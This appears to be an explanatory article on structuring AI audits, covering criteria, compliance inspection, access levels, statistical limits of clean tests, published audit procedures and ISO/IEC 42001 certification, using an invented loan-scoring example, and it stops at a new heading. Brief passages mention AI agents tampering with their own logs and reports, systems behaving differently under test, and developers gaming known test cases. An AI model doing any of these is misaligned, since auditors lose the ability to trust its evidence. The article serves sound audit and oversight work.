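# How AI system audits are structured: objectives, compliance inspection, testing and the conclusions they support

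## What an AI audit sets out to show, what it inspects and what it tests with

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against criteria fixed in advance. It ends in a stated conclusion, for instance that a hiring tool meets a legal requirement or that a developer follows its own safety policy. The practice and much of its vocabulary come from accounting, where outside firms check a company's books for people who cannot do so themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists these reasons for an audit: complying with regulation, certification, checking developers' claims, monitoring internal practices and searching for vulnerabilities.

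The objective and criteria of an AI audit define the question it has to answer. In a compliance inspection, the auditor compares documents, records, controls and staff accounts with those criteria. The testing resources, which are the available access, data, tools, expertise and time, determine what the auditor can measure directly. A sound conclusion needs a clear objective, an inspection and adequate testing resources, all directed at the same question.

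### Audits, evaluations and inspections

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. A report that a model answers 83% of a set of medical questions correctly is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit once someone has set which questions the model must answer and how many it must get right, and an auditor has to say whether it passed.

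In practice, the term "audit" is used more loosely than this. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, include independence in the definition of an audit. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would likewise call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for the examination of the technology and "assurance" for that examination combined with a review of the organisation's processes. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI components work together and found large gaps between them and traditional audit expectations. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. The criteria in a report are therefore more useful to a reader than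 its label.

A regulator's inspection can look much like an audit, since inspectors also ask for documents and may run tests. But its purpose can differ, as Galdon Clavell notes in *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), written for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. (The checklist is not the board's official position.) An authority may inspect to get evidence of an infringement, and its inspection covers only the processing of personal data. An inspector with that aim can stop at the first clear breach. If she finds none, she has not shown that the system meets a standard, because she may have checked only what a complaint was about. An auditor must give the reader a conclusion on the whole objective, whether favourable or not.

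### Objective and criteria

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to score personal loan applications from 0 to 100. The model recommends approval at 50 or above and refusal below that. Bank policy requires a loan officer to review every application that scores between 45 and 50 before a refusal goes out. Some customers suspect that the model treats women differently, and the bank hires an auditor.

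An audit's objective should be a question that a test could answer. No finding could settle "Is the model fair?", so the auditor narrows it: during 2025, did the model give different recommendations to applicants who differed only in their recorded sex? The audit applies two criteria. Changing the recorded sex may change the recommendation in at most 1% of applications, and an officer must have reviewed every refusal with a score between 45 and 50. The scope is personal loans in 2025 and every version of the model in service that year. It excludes mortgages and the bank's advertising.

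Each of these choices can miss something. A model that ignored the sex field but marked down part-time work, which more women than men do, would pass the swap test because swapping the field would not change any recommendation. Statistical parity, which Cen and Alur write as a limit on the gap between two groups' selection rates, would catch this by comparing approval rates for women and men. But it would also flag a gap that arose only because the two groups of applicants had different incomes. The choice of criterion has to come from the law or the bank's own promises, because testing cannot settle it.

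Galdon Clavell observes that an audit starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Choosing different criteria does not change this.

### Inspecting records and controls

Compliance inspection, as one layer of an audit, begins with documents. Using Galdon Clavell's checklist, for example, an auditor checks whether the system has a version history with the training parameters for each version, and whether its developers have set thresholds for interpreting its outputs and named the contexts in which nobody should use it. For documents such as impact assessments and data-sharing agreements, the auditor records either a link or the organisation's justification for having none. At the bank, the auditor would ask for the model's documentation and change log, the review policy and the officers' review records.

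A policy document shows only that someone wrote a policy, so auditors use two kinds of procedure to find out what people and systems do. The clearest account of these procedures comes from financial auditing. Under *AS 2301*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, an auditor responds to risk with tests of controls and substantive procedures. A control is a safeguard that should prevent or catch errors, such as the loan officer's review. A test of controls checks that the safeguard exists and works. A substantive procedure checks the outcome directly. For example, the auditor runs pairs of applications through the model and counts the recommendations that change.

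Controls can fail in their design or in their operation. The design is sound if the review would catch wrong refusals when a competent officer carries it out as prescribed. If officers see only the score and not the application, the design is bad, however faithfully they follow it. Operation concerns what officers actually did and over what period. An auditor who relies on a control needs evidence that it worked during the entire period of reliance, and a test in June does not cover July to December. She must then find out whether anything changed and gather more evidence for those months.

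The PCAOB also ranks types of evidence from weakest to strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance of the control. In the bank, these would mean asking the manager whether reviews happen, watching an officer for an afternoon, pulling the records of 60 refusals spread over the year, and reviewing the same 60 files again to see whether the results match. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. This rule is a useful standard for judging AI audits, many of which rely heavily on interviews.

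Neither kind of test can replace the other. The PCAOB forbids auditors to infer that a control is effective because substantive tests found no errors. The model may have made no errors near the threshold that year, leaving the officers nothing to catch. Conversely, an auditor who finds a perfect record of reviews for scores between 45 and 50 learns nothing about a woman who scored 40 but would have scored 52 as a man, because no officer saw her file.

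Sometimes substantive tests cannot support a conclusion on their own, even in principle. The PCAOB warns that when information exists only in electronic form, its value as evidence usually depends on the controls over its accuracy and completeness. AI audits are nearly always in this position. The loan auditor's sample comes from the bank's own database, and if the export silently omits incomplete applications, her test won't cover them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The evidence for an audit opinion usually comes from the audited system itself, as activity logs and the agent's own reports, and the agent or the companies that supply and host it could tamper with them. An auditor can reduce the problem, for example by submitting some applications of her own and checking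 that they appear in the log, but she can rarely eliminate it.

### Access, and the claim it has to support

Access is the most debated testing resource. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The loan examples in the table are illustrations.

| Access | What the auditor can do | In the loan audit |
|---|---|---|
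| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in recorded sex |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as probabilities | See the unrounded score behind each recommendation, and so notice near misses |
| White-box | Examine all the internals, including the learned parameters, and retrain the model | Trace which inputs move the score, and search systematically for applicants whose recommendation changes |
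| Contextual ("outside-the-box") | Read documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Discover that the model learned from the past decisions of human loan officers |

Source code sits on the border. Casper and colleagues count it as contextual, Cen and Alur as white-box.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing alone is weak. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and rare failures go undetected. The auditor also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the fault.

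Cen and Alur ask what an auditor could prove with access to the training data, the training procedure, the model "skeleton" (its architecture without the learned parameters) or the finished model. The same data, procedure and skeleton can produce many models that behave differently, so studying them cannot establish how a particular model behaves. They conclude that an auditor needs at least black-box access to the finished model. Such access also exposes few trade secrets, works unchanged across different designs, and allows tests on cases that have not yet arisen.

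How much more an auditor needs depends on the claim. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, Cen and Alur's running example, concern selection rates, which an auditor may be able to check with little beyond queries and good information about who applies. If the claim is that the developer followed good practice or did not intend to discriminate, queries are not enough, and the auditor has to see records and talk to people.

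To make this exact, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Write *f* for the model and *g*(*f*) for a quantity that is zero or less when the model complies. For the bank, *g*(*f*) is the share of applications whose recommendation changes with recorded sex, minus 0.01. The auditor then has to choose a starting presumption:

- Presumption of compliance: assume *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, and find against the bank only on strong evidence.
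- Presumption of non-compliance: assume *g*(*f*) > 0, and clear the bank only on strong evidence.

The choice of starting presumption determines who bears the burden of proof and whether the bank benefits from handing over data. Suppose the bank supplies ten applications and none of the recommendations changes. Under a presumption of compliance, the bank passes, even though ten clean results are compatible with a true rate of changed recommendations as high as 26%. It therefore has an incentive to supply as little data as possible. Under a presumption of non-compliance, ten applications are far too few to pass, so the bank has an incentive to supply more. Cen and Alur add that a test can reject the starting presumption with statistical significance but can never confirm it that way. An auditor can therefore reach a "statistically significant" finding of compliance only by starting from a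 presumption of non-compliance.

The auditor then sets the rate of false alarms she will tolerate, states her assumptions about how the evidence arose, and adopts a rule for turning evidence into a decision. From these assumptions she can work out what further access she needs. For example, if she wants to draw conclusions about all applicants, she must know how the sample relates to them, which she cannot learn from queries alone.

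The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is often insufficient. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure that has to scale cannot be adapted to every system. Cen and Alur overstate their case when they write that the results of black-box audits of AI are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the auditor is querying the same version that customers get and the system does not behave differently under test. They leave manipulation to future work. The loan auditor has to return to the change log, which is part of compliance inspection, to find out which version she is querying.

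### What a clean test proves

Suppose the auditor draws 300 applications at random from the year's files, submits each one twice, switching the recorded sex the second time, and finds that no recommendation changes. She can then put an upper limit on the failure rate, though she has not shown that it is zero.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one trial comes out clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent trials all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives the 95% upper bound:

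*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%, which just meets the bank's 1% criterion. For 30 trials it is 9.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the general formula for small medical trials and warns against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no harm appeared in limited data. In its example, seven patients without hearing loss support only the conclusion, at 90% confidence, that a therapy causes it in fewer than 31% of patients.

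If even one of the 300 recommendations changes, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The auditor can no longer say that the model meets the criterion, but she has not shown that it fails either, so she needs more trials.

Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. To keep the chance of missing the harm entirely below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true rate of harm is 1 in 100, 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, is large enough only for the 1 in 100 rate. At 1 in 1,000, a model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

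The bound also applies only to the population the sample came from. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, using each subgroup's own sample size. If 40 of the bank's 300 applicants were over 60, the upper bound for that group is about 7%.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor saves time by taking 30 real applications and making ten slight variants of each, she still has 300 pairs, but variants of the same application tend to pass or fail together. As a first approximation, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within it are. With clusters of ten and a ρ of only 0.1, 300 trials give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the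 ceiling nearly doubles to 1.9%. For near-copies of one application, ρ would probably be higher than 0.1.

The test must also be able to detect the fault. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the problem and reporting how often the procedure finds it. The bank's auditor could build a copy of the scorer with a deliberate penalty for women. If her method misses that penalty, then finding no penalty in the real model is weak evidence that none exists.

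The most damaging failure is a mismatch between test cases and real use, because adding more test cases of the same kind does not fix it. Suppose the auditor writes 300 applications, all describing salaried people with complete files. Among the bank's real applicants, 40% are self-employed or have gaps in their records, and for one in ten of these the recommendation changes with sex. The true failure rate is then 4%, but she finds no failures, and would find none with 300,000 such cases. Kaur argues more generally that harm may be concentrated in cases that are very rare in the test but very common in real use, so a clean test result puts no upper bound on the rate of harm in use. The auditor can restore the bound only with a linking assumption, some reason to believe that test cases and real cases behave alike, and the bound is only as reliable as that reason.

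Kaur measured this gap for chatbots by comparing prompts from AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur notes that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The benchmarks might be closer to real attackers' prompts, but no large public collection of those seems to exist.

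### From evidence to conclusion

An auditor also has to say how much confidence her conclusion should give. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Every engagement under it offers either reasonable or limited assurance, according to *assurance engagements*, a summary from ACCA, an accountants' professional body. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and auditors word it positively, as in "in our opinion, the model met the criteria." Limited assurance rests on less work and is usually worded negatively, as in "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the model did not meet the criteria." Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to a scale for the largest AI developers, and warn that audits at the lower levels may find honest mistakes but are less likely to find deliberate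 deception.

The 95% in the rule of three accounts only for bad luck in drawing the sample. Readers can easily confuse it with the assurance level, which is a different quantity. A doctored log, an outdated version on the test server or a review policy that lapsed in March would make the conclusion wrong without changing the 95%. Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold. If the bank retrains its model in January, the result from the 300 clean pairs applies to a model it no longer uses.

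The loan audit needs all three layers. Without criteria, the auditor can report that 0.4% of recommendations changed, but nobody can say whether the bank passed. Without inspection, she has 300 clean pairs from November but doesn't know that a different version was in service until August. Without testing, she has a policy that forbids the use of sex in lending, signed by the right people, but doesn't know what the model does.

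Layers that address different questions are harder to spot, because each looks sound by itself. Suppose the objective concerns the treatment of women, but the inspection finds the data protection paperwork complete and the test shows that the model predicts defaults with 91% accuracy. Both findings may be true, but the customers who complained still have no answer. A subtler mismatch occurs when the objective concerns the bank's lending decisions and the test covers only the model's recommendations, because officers can overrule the model between 45 and 50 and may do so more readily for men. Davis and colleagues note that auditors in aerospace test evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. For the bank, that means following applications through to the letter the customer receives.

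## Published procedures for auditing machine-learning systems

Several research groups have published procedures for auditing machine-learning systems, with separate stages for planning, inspection and testing. The procedures differ mainly in who chooses the criteria and who supplies the evidence, and both choices limit what an auditor can conclude.

### Two early frameworks

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, wrote a procedure for auditors who work inside the company that builds the system. Most of the team worked at Google. The auditors examine a product before launch, and their criteria are the company's own AI principles, such as privacy or non-discrimination. There are five stages, which the authors shorten to SMACTR:

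| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Confirm the product's purpose and the principles that apply | Ethical review and social impact assessment; the product team's requirements |
| Mapping | Find out who builds what, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the expected development records exist | Audit checklist; model cards (a model's intended uses and performance); datasheets (a dataset's origin and contents) |
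| Testing | Try to provoke the failures that matter most | Test results; a chart rating each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | Repair plan; history of design decisions; summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where engineers use a "failure modes and effects analysis" to identify the ways a design could go wrong. The auditors use the list to decide what to test first, which links inspection to testing.

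Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During mapping, the auditors notice that it would exclude people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people. The datasheet also shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the feature. The other product screens reports of child abuse. A missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family, so the company might cancel the project after the audit.

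Both cases are hypothetical, so they show how the stages fit together but not whether auditors who follow them find real faults. The criteria are also incomplete. Raji and colleagues do not specify, for example, how small the difference in a classifier's performance between groups must be, and say only that the field could develop such thresholds.

Stodt and Reich (2021), in *Machine Learning Development Audit Framework*, organise an audit around what the auditor examines: the application's risks, the training data's quality and the model itself. They tried their framework on a model that predicts faults in steel plates. They single out training data as one reason it is hard to prove that a model behaves as required. A rare type of fault, for example, might hardly appear in the data, so the model could miss it and still score well overall. An auditor who looked only at the overall score would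 not notice.

### Planning with a lifecycle map

In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues credited Raji and colleagues with a major contribution but wanted a procedure that outside auditors could also use, at any point in a system's life. They adapted one from ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors. The adapted procedure has three phases: planning, fieldwork and reporting.

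The main planning tool is a lifecycle map, a diagram of the work that goes into building and running a machine-learning system. It has four parts:

- formalisation, in which the organisation decides what the system is for and how to measure success
- data management
- model management
- deployment.

Each part contains smaller steps, such as data collection or the logging of live use. For any step, the auditor can ask for documentation, a version history and the name of the person responsible. The auditor and the auditee use the map to agree on which steps the audit will cover, which also produces a list of documents to request.

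The same map guides the risk assessment. Auditors in other fields can consult records of past failures, but machine learning has few good ones. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore took questions from the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and linked each one to steps on the map. An auditor who selects the user-experience step, for instance, gets a question about whether the organisation surveys users to find out if they understand the system's decisions. This saves work, but an auditor who mistakenly leaves out a step also loses its questions, including any that would have exposed the mistake.

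### Compliance testing and custom testing

During fieldwork, the auditor gathers evidence from disclosed information and through granted access. Disclosed information is what the developers have written down, for example in datasheets and model cards. Granted access lets the auditor query the database, send inputs to the model and run experiments. If a model card reports 94% accuracy, an auditor with only disclosed information has to trust the figure, but one with access can check it by running the model on labelled cases. This distinction concerns whether the auditor can produce evidence herself, whereas Casper and colleagues' four kinds of access describe how much of a system she can see. She still depends on the auditee for access, which Benbouzid and colleagues expect organisations to arrange case by case.

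The auditor then carries out compliance testing, looking for differences between the specification and what the developers built. She might find that they failed to document how they collected the data, or that they measured quality with an unsuitable metric. Much of this work is compliance inspection in the sense used for the bank's loan model, but it can also include measurements.

Compliance testing cannot find flaws in the specification, because the auditor judges the system against that specification. One of the pilot systems described below is a care robot that stops an exercise when it recognises pain in a patient's face. Suppose its specification requires it to recognise 95% of pained expressions, and the auditor finds that it recognises 98%. The robot complies, but Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face so much that pain hardly shows, and for patients with that condition the robot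 would continue the exercise. Repeating the test thousands of times would not reveal this, because the test and the specification are both based on the assumption that pain is visible.

Metrics cause a similar problem. Benbouzid and colleagues count more than 20 metrics for the quality of a machine-learning model, many of which contradict one another. A developer can choose to comply with one on which the system does well. Benbouzid and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, as evidence that a system can meet its specification and still be unacceptable.

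They offer two remedies. The developers can write a structured argument for why the system is good enough to use, stating their assumptions and evidence so that the auditor can challenge each one, or the auditor can design custom tests of things the developers did not consider. To test the robot, the auditor could recruit patients with stiff faces, ask them to press a button when something hurts, and count how often the robot stops.

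Custom tests make audits harder to compare, as Benbouzid and colleagues acknowledge. If two auditors test rival robots under different conditions, one of them in poor light, both robots may pass, but a hospital choosing between them cannot tell which is safer. An auditor's results also become harder to compare if she changes her tests from one year to the next. She could reduce the problem by running a common set of tests first and reporting her own separately, in enough detail for others to repeat them.

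In the reporting phase, the auditor compiles the results and sets the conditions for the next audit, which can be a date or an event such as a move into a new social setting or a build-up of complaints. Since test conditions may differ from real use, Benbouzid and colleagues also suggest automatic checks during operation. For example, the system could calculate a fairness measure over each batch of outputs and log every result below 95% for the next auditor to read.

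### First pilot: a calibration system

Benbouzid and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems from members of etami, the research consortium behind their project. The first, from an industrial supplier, recommends settings for a complex safety component. The component has to work in all conditions, including at different temperatures and on slopes, and trained engineers used to calibrate it by hand. The model uses their knowledge to produce a list of settings ranked by performance. An engineer then chooses one and applies it manually. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead machine-learning developer and the lead designer of the user interface.

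The auditors examined documentation, roles and ownership for formalisation, model management and deployment. They left out data management because the data came from an older system that had already been scrutinised, and the new system collected no more. They also report that they could not obtain the actual data and all the models from development, since some were no longer accessible. The scope therefore depended on what was available as well as on risk.

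The audit covered three concerns:

- **Privacy:** The auditors made no recommendation, because the system collects no data from its users and already complied with data protection law.
- **Transparency:** The interface did not clearly show how uncertain the recommendations were, or that the engineer should still use her own judgement. The auditors worried that engineers would rely on the list too much.
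- **Robustness and safety:** The auditors asked the developers to document what performance counts as acceptable in different conditions. They also recommended adversarial tests of unusual cases once a beta version existed.

To measure over-reliance, the auditors suggested logging the engineers' choices, which the system did not record, and checking them afterwards. They also suggested shuffling the list as an experiment. Logs alone might show that engineers nearly always pick the top setting, but they should do that if it is the best one. If they still pick the top setting after someone moves a worse one there, they are trusting the ranking instead of judging the settings.

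Benbouzid and colleagues do not report running this experiment or any other test of the system. An appendix lists 25 lifecycle steps and marks nine as "not known". These include the evaluation metrics and all five steps of model management, from the model's specification to its quality assessment, even though model management was in scope. The auditors therefore had little to compare the model with. Their evidence supports the conclusion that the interface and the records had gaps, but no conclusion about whether the recommended settings were safe. The appendix also describes the context as "non-safety critical", which is hard to reconcile with a safety component that must work in all conditions.

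The paper proposes colouring the lifecycle map to show how much an audit covered, with blue for the steps that the auditors inspected. This could be useful in any audit report, but the paper gives yellow two meanings. The text uses it for steps that were not relevant, while the captions to both pilots' maps use it for steps that were expected but missing. Readers need to know which is meant, because only a missing step is a reason for concern.

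### Second pilot: a care robot

The second system was the vision module of GARMI, a humanoid robot that helps elderly people at home and lets doctors treat them remotely. Its cameras record colour and depth. The software uses the images to locate the patient's joints and analyse the patient's facial expression. If the software detects pain during a rehabilitation exercise, the robot stops and goes into standby.

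GARMI was still a research project, and the auditors found too few records about the data and the model to audit the whole system. The auditors sent the team a questionnaire based on the Commission's list. The project lead, a robotics researcher and the ethicists who had earlier assessed the project took part. One of the paper's authors worked at the Munich robotics institute that runs the project, so the pilot was not an independent audit.

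The auditors asked the team to specify its data and models precisely and to keep versions of both, and suggested adapting datasheets and model cards to do this. They also found that the team had not yet shown that the vision module, which records patients' faces, gestures and body movements, complied with EU data protection law. They postponed questions of discrimination until there was more evidence. They do not report testing how often the module misses pain, which is the failure most likely to hurt a patient. The pilot shows that an early audit can identify which records developers should keep, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the robot's vision works.

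Benbouzid and colleagues list several shortcomings that the pilots exposed. Some systems cannot be audited, because the auditor gets no access or the records do not exist, so auditors need criteria for checking this before planning. No single procedure suits every system: some audits need only light fieldwork, and others need auditors who can build their own tests. Audits that start late cost more, because by then it is hard to trace a failure to its cause. Auditors also lack a good database of past failures. Public collections of incidents exist, but an auditor would need to know which safeguards failed, which worked and under what conditions. The paper's most serious criticism is that audits depend heavily on specifications written by the audited organisation, which can leave blind spots.

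### The criterion audit

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) deal with this dependence in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* by fixing the criteria in advance and making them public. In their "criterion audit", modeled on financial auditing, an independent outside auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. All the authors worked for BABL AI, which sells such audits, and they have used the method for bias audits of hiring tools in New York City.

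Each criterion must be specific enough for an auditor to say clearly whether the evidence satisfies it. One criterion requires the organisation to define the duties of whoever is accountable for the risk of biased outcomes. The auditor looks for evidence that this person or committee can influence changes to the product. A job description might not be enough, but minutes showing that the committee had delayed a release would be good evidence.

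The audit has five steps:

1. **Scoping:** The auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. **Submission:** The auditee submits documents for the criteria. The auditor can ask for more documents or for interviews, and then forms a first opinion on whether the evidence, if true, satisfies each criterion.
3. **Verification:** The auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by examining communication logs or watching the auditee repeat a calculation. She then forms her final opinion.
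4. **Publication:** The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and her formal opinion. The auditee may first check the report for factual errors and important omissions.
5. **Certification:** The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the auditee normally tests the system and the auditor judges the quality of the tests. They call this indirect verification, as distinct from direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests. They chose it partly because it is efficient, since a company with an internal audit team can submit the documents that Raji and colleagues' procedure produces. They also argue that it makes the auditor more independent, because someone who has designed and run a test may find it hard to judge it impartially.

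This argument has some merit, but it concerns the auditor's independence from the test, not from the auditee. Under indirect verification, the auditee's staff choose the data, the method and when to stop testing. Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

Lam and colleagues also admit that fixed criteria can be no better than the law behind them. If the law requires the wrong thing, a criterion audit will confirm that the system does the wrong thing, much as compliance testing does when a specification is flawed. Another weakness is "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to pass it. Lam and colleagues warn that little prevents this in AI auditing, and that an auditing firm that adopts strict independence rules may lose business.

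### When the auditee selects the evidence

Verifying each document does not solve the problem of selection, because an auditee can mislead with documents that are all genuine. Suppose that the bank's loan model changes its recommendation with recorded sex in slightly more than 1% of applications, which breaks the bank's limit. A random sample of 300 pairs will still come out clean about 5% of the time. If the bank draws ten such samples, the chance that at least one is clean is

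1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The bank can then submit the clean sample and leave out the other nine. An auditor who watches the bank repeat the calculation will see zero changes again, and every figure in the submission will be correct. But the 95% bound no longer holds, because it assumes a single sample that nobody chose for its result. To restore the bound, the auditor has to draw the sample herself or set the test plan before anyone runs it. She can also ask for a record of every test run, provided the bank cannot edit it.

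In a criterion audit, the auditee cannot easily hide a whole topic, because a criterion without evidence counts as unmet. It can more easily leave out evidence within a criterion, as the ten samples show. The auditor can ask for more, but only if she suspects that something is missing.

Benbouzid and colleagues' procedure has a different weakness, which is that the auditor and auditee settle the scope together. An entire part of the lifecycle can therefore be left out, as data management was in the calibration pilot. The procedure's best safeguard is the access granted to the auditor, who can use it to produce evidence that the auditee did not choose. Neither pilot report describes an auditor using that access to test the system.

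An auditor who follows Stodt and Reich in examining training data can find errors and gaps in it, but may not discover that someone removed awkward records before handing it over. To check for this in the steel plates dataset, the auditor could compare it with the factory's own production records.

Internal auditors can question colleagues and examine systems directly, so product teams have less opportunity to hide things from them than from any other auditors. In Raji and colleagues' procedure, the company does most of the selection. It writes the principles, decides which products to audit and controls what outsiders learn of the results. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors also share their employer's interests, and note that in other regulated industries internal audits are only one of several required checks.

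### Later work on the procedures

Davis and colleagues included Benbouzid and colleagues' paper in their review of 58 documents. The difficulties in the pilots are common. Nearly three-quarters of the audits in the review were internal, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. More than half of the documents did not explicitly identify the auditor.

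*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *Pragmatic auditing*, addresses the problem of missing records. It provides templates for documenting data, models and applications, designed to meet the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It treats each version of a document as fixed, so an auditor can later reconstruct what the system was like at a given time.

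To improve the templates, Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers, developers, managers and lawyers. Thirteen did not know what the Act required them to document. Some developers saw no reason to record hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, until the interviewers explained that an auditor can use them to look for sources of bias. Others worried that full documentation would give away trade secrets, or doubted that busy teams would keep it up to date unless software filled in much of it.

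An auditor still needs access to verify what a completed template discloses, but the template can help her decide where to test. Lucaj and colleagues filled one in for a model that extracts body outlines from customers' photos so that an online shop can recommend clothing sizes. The model worked equally well across genders and skin tones but less well for some body shapes. Even for those, its average error was smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure. They still advise testing the sizing system from end to end, because small errors in the outline can grow as they pass through the other components.

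## Certification of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An organisation that wants to show it follows the standard hires a certifier, whose auditors examine its procedures. If the procedures meet the standard, the certifier issues a certificate that is valid for three years. Almost all of the work is compliance inspection, and the auditors can finish it without sending any input to a model.

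### What the standard requires

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to set goals, pursue them and correct its mistakes. At the bank with the loan model, it would include the rule on who can approve a new version, the schedule for checking recommendations and the procedure for handling complaints. The model is one of the things the management system controls.

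ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023). The standard requires them to decide which activities their management system covers, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of their AI systems and the systems' effects on people, and choose controls. They must then carry out their plans, audit themselves, report to senior management and fix what went wrong.

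Much of the work for certification produces documents. *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024), a checklist from the certifier SIS Certifications, lists at least eight documents for the clauses on context and leadership alone, including a list of interested parties and a statement of commitment from top management.

The standard requires the bank to define how it will test the loan model and what result is good enough, but it does not set the performance level. The bank could allow an applicant's recorded sex to alter 1% of recommendations, or 5%. The law might forbid 5%, and the bank has to take legal requirements into account, but ISO/IEC 42001 adds no limit of its own. Benbouzid and colleagues' worry about specifications written by the audited organisation therefore applies here too.

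### The statement of applicability

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as documenting tests, keeping event logs and recording where data came from. An organisation does not have to adopt them all. It chooses in these steps:

1. It identifies the risks of its AI systems and rates them by likelihood and consequence.
2. It decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs to do so.
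3. It compares its controls with the annex, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one. It can also add controls of its own.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and gives the reasons for including or excluding them.
5. Its managers approve the plan and accept the risks that remain.

Suppose the bank excludes the control on suppliers because its own staff built the loan model. The auditor can reject this reason after learning that the bank buys applicants' credit histories from another company, since errors in those histories would affect the model's recommendations.

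The auditor will find it harder to catch a risk that the bank never identified. If nobody at the bank considered that marking down applicants for part-time work could disadvantage women, the risk assessment will omit that risk and the statement of applicability will include no control for it, so the two documents will still be consistent. She can notice the omission only if she knows enough about lending models to look for it.

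### The certification audit

The audit has two stages. In ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a certifier's description of its service, stage 1 covers the client's risk methodology, governance and accountability. Stage 2 covers how governance works in practice, including whether the management system matches the AI systems in use.

In stage 1, the auditor would read the bank's risk assessment and statement of applicability, and check that the bank had audited itself. If it had not, she would probably advise it to postpone stage 2. In stage 2, she might test controls by picking five changes to the loan model and asking for the risk assessment, test report and approval for each. If the version that went live in August had no approval, she would record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. If a nonconformity puts the whole system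 in doubt, the certifier must verify the correction before it issues a certificate. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to certify the bank.

The auditor also reads the test reports, but she usually relies on the bank's measurements, as in the indirect verification that Lam and colleagues describe. She can confirm that the bank ran its fairness test and that a manager signed the result, but she might not notice if the bank filed only its best run.

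After certification, the auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit. They look at a sample of the management system, along with complaints, changes and the correction of earlier faults. In the third year they audit the whole system again.

### Rules for certifiers

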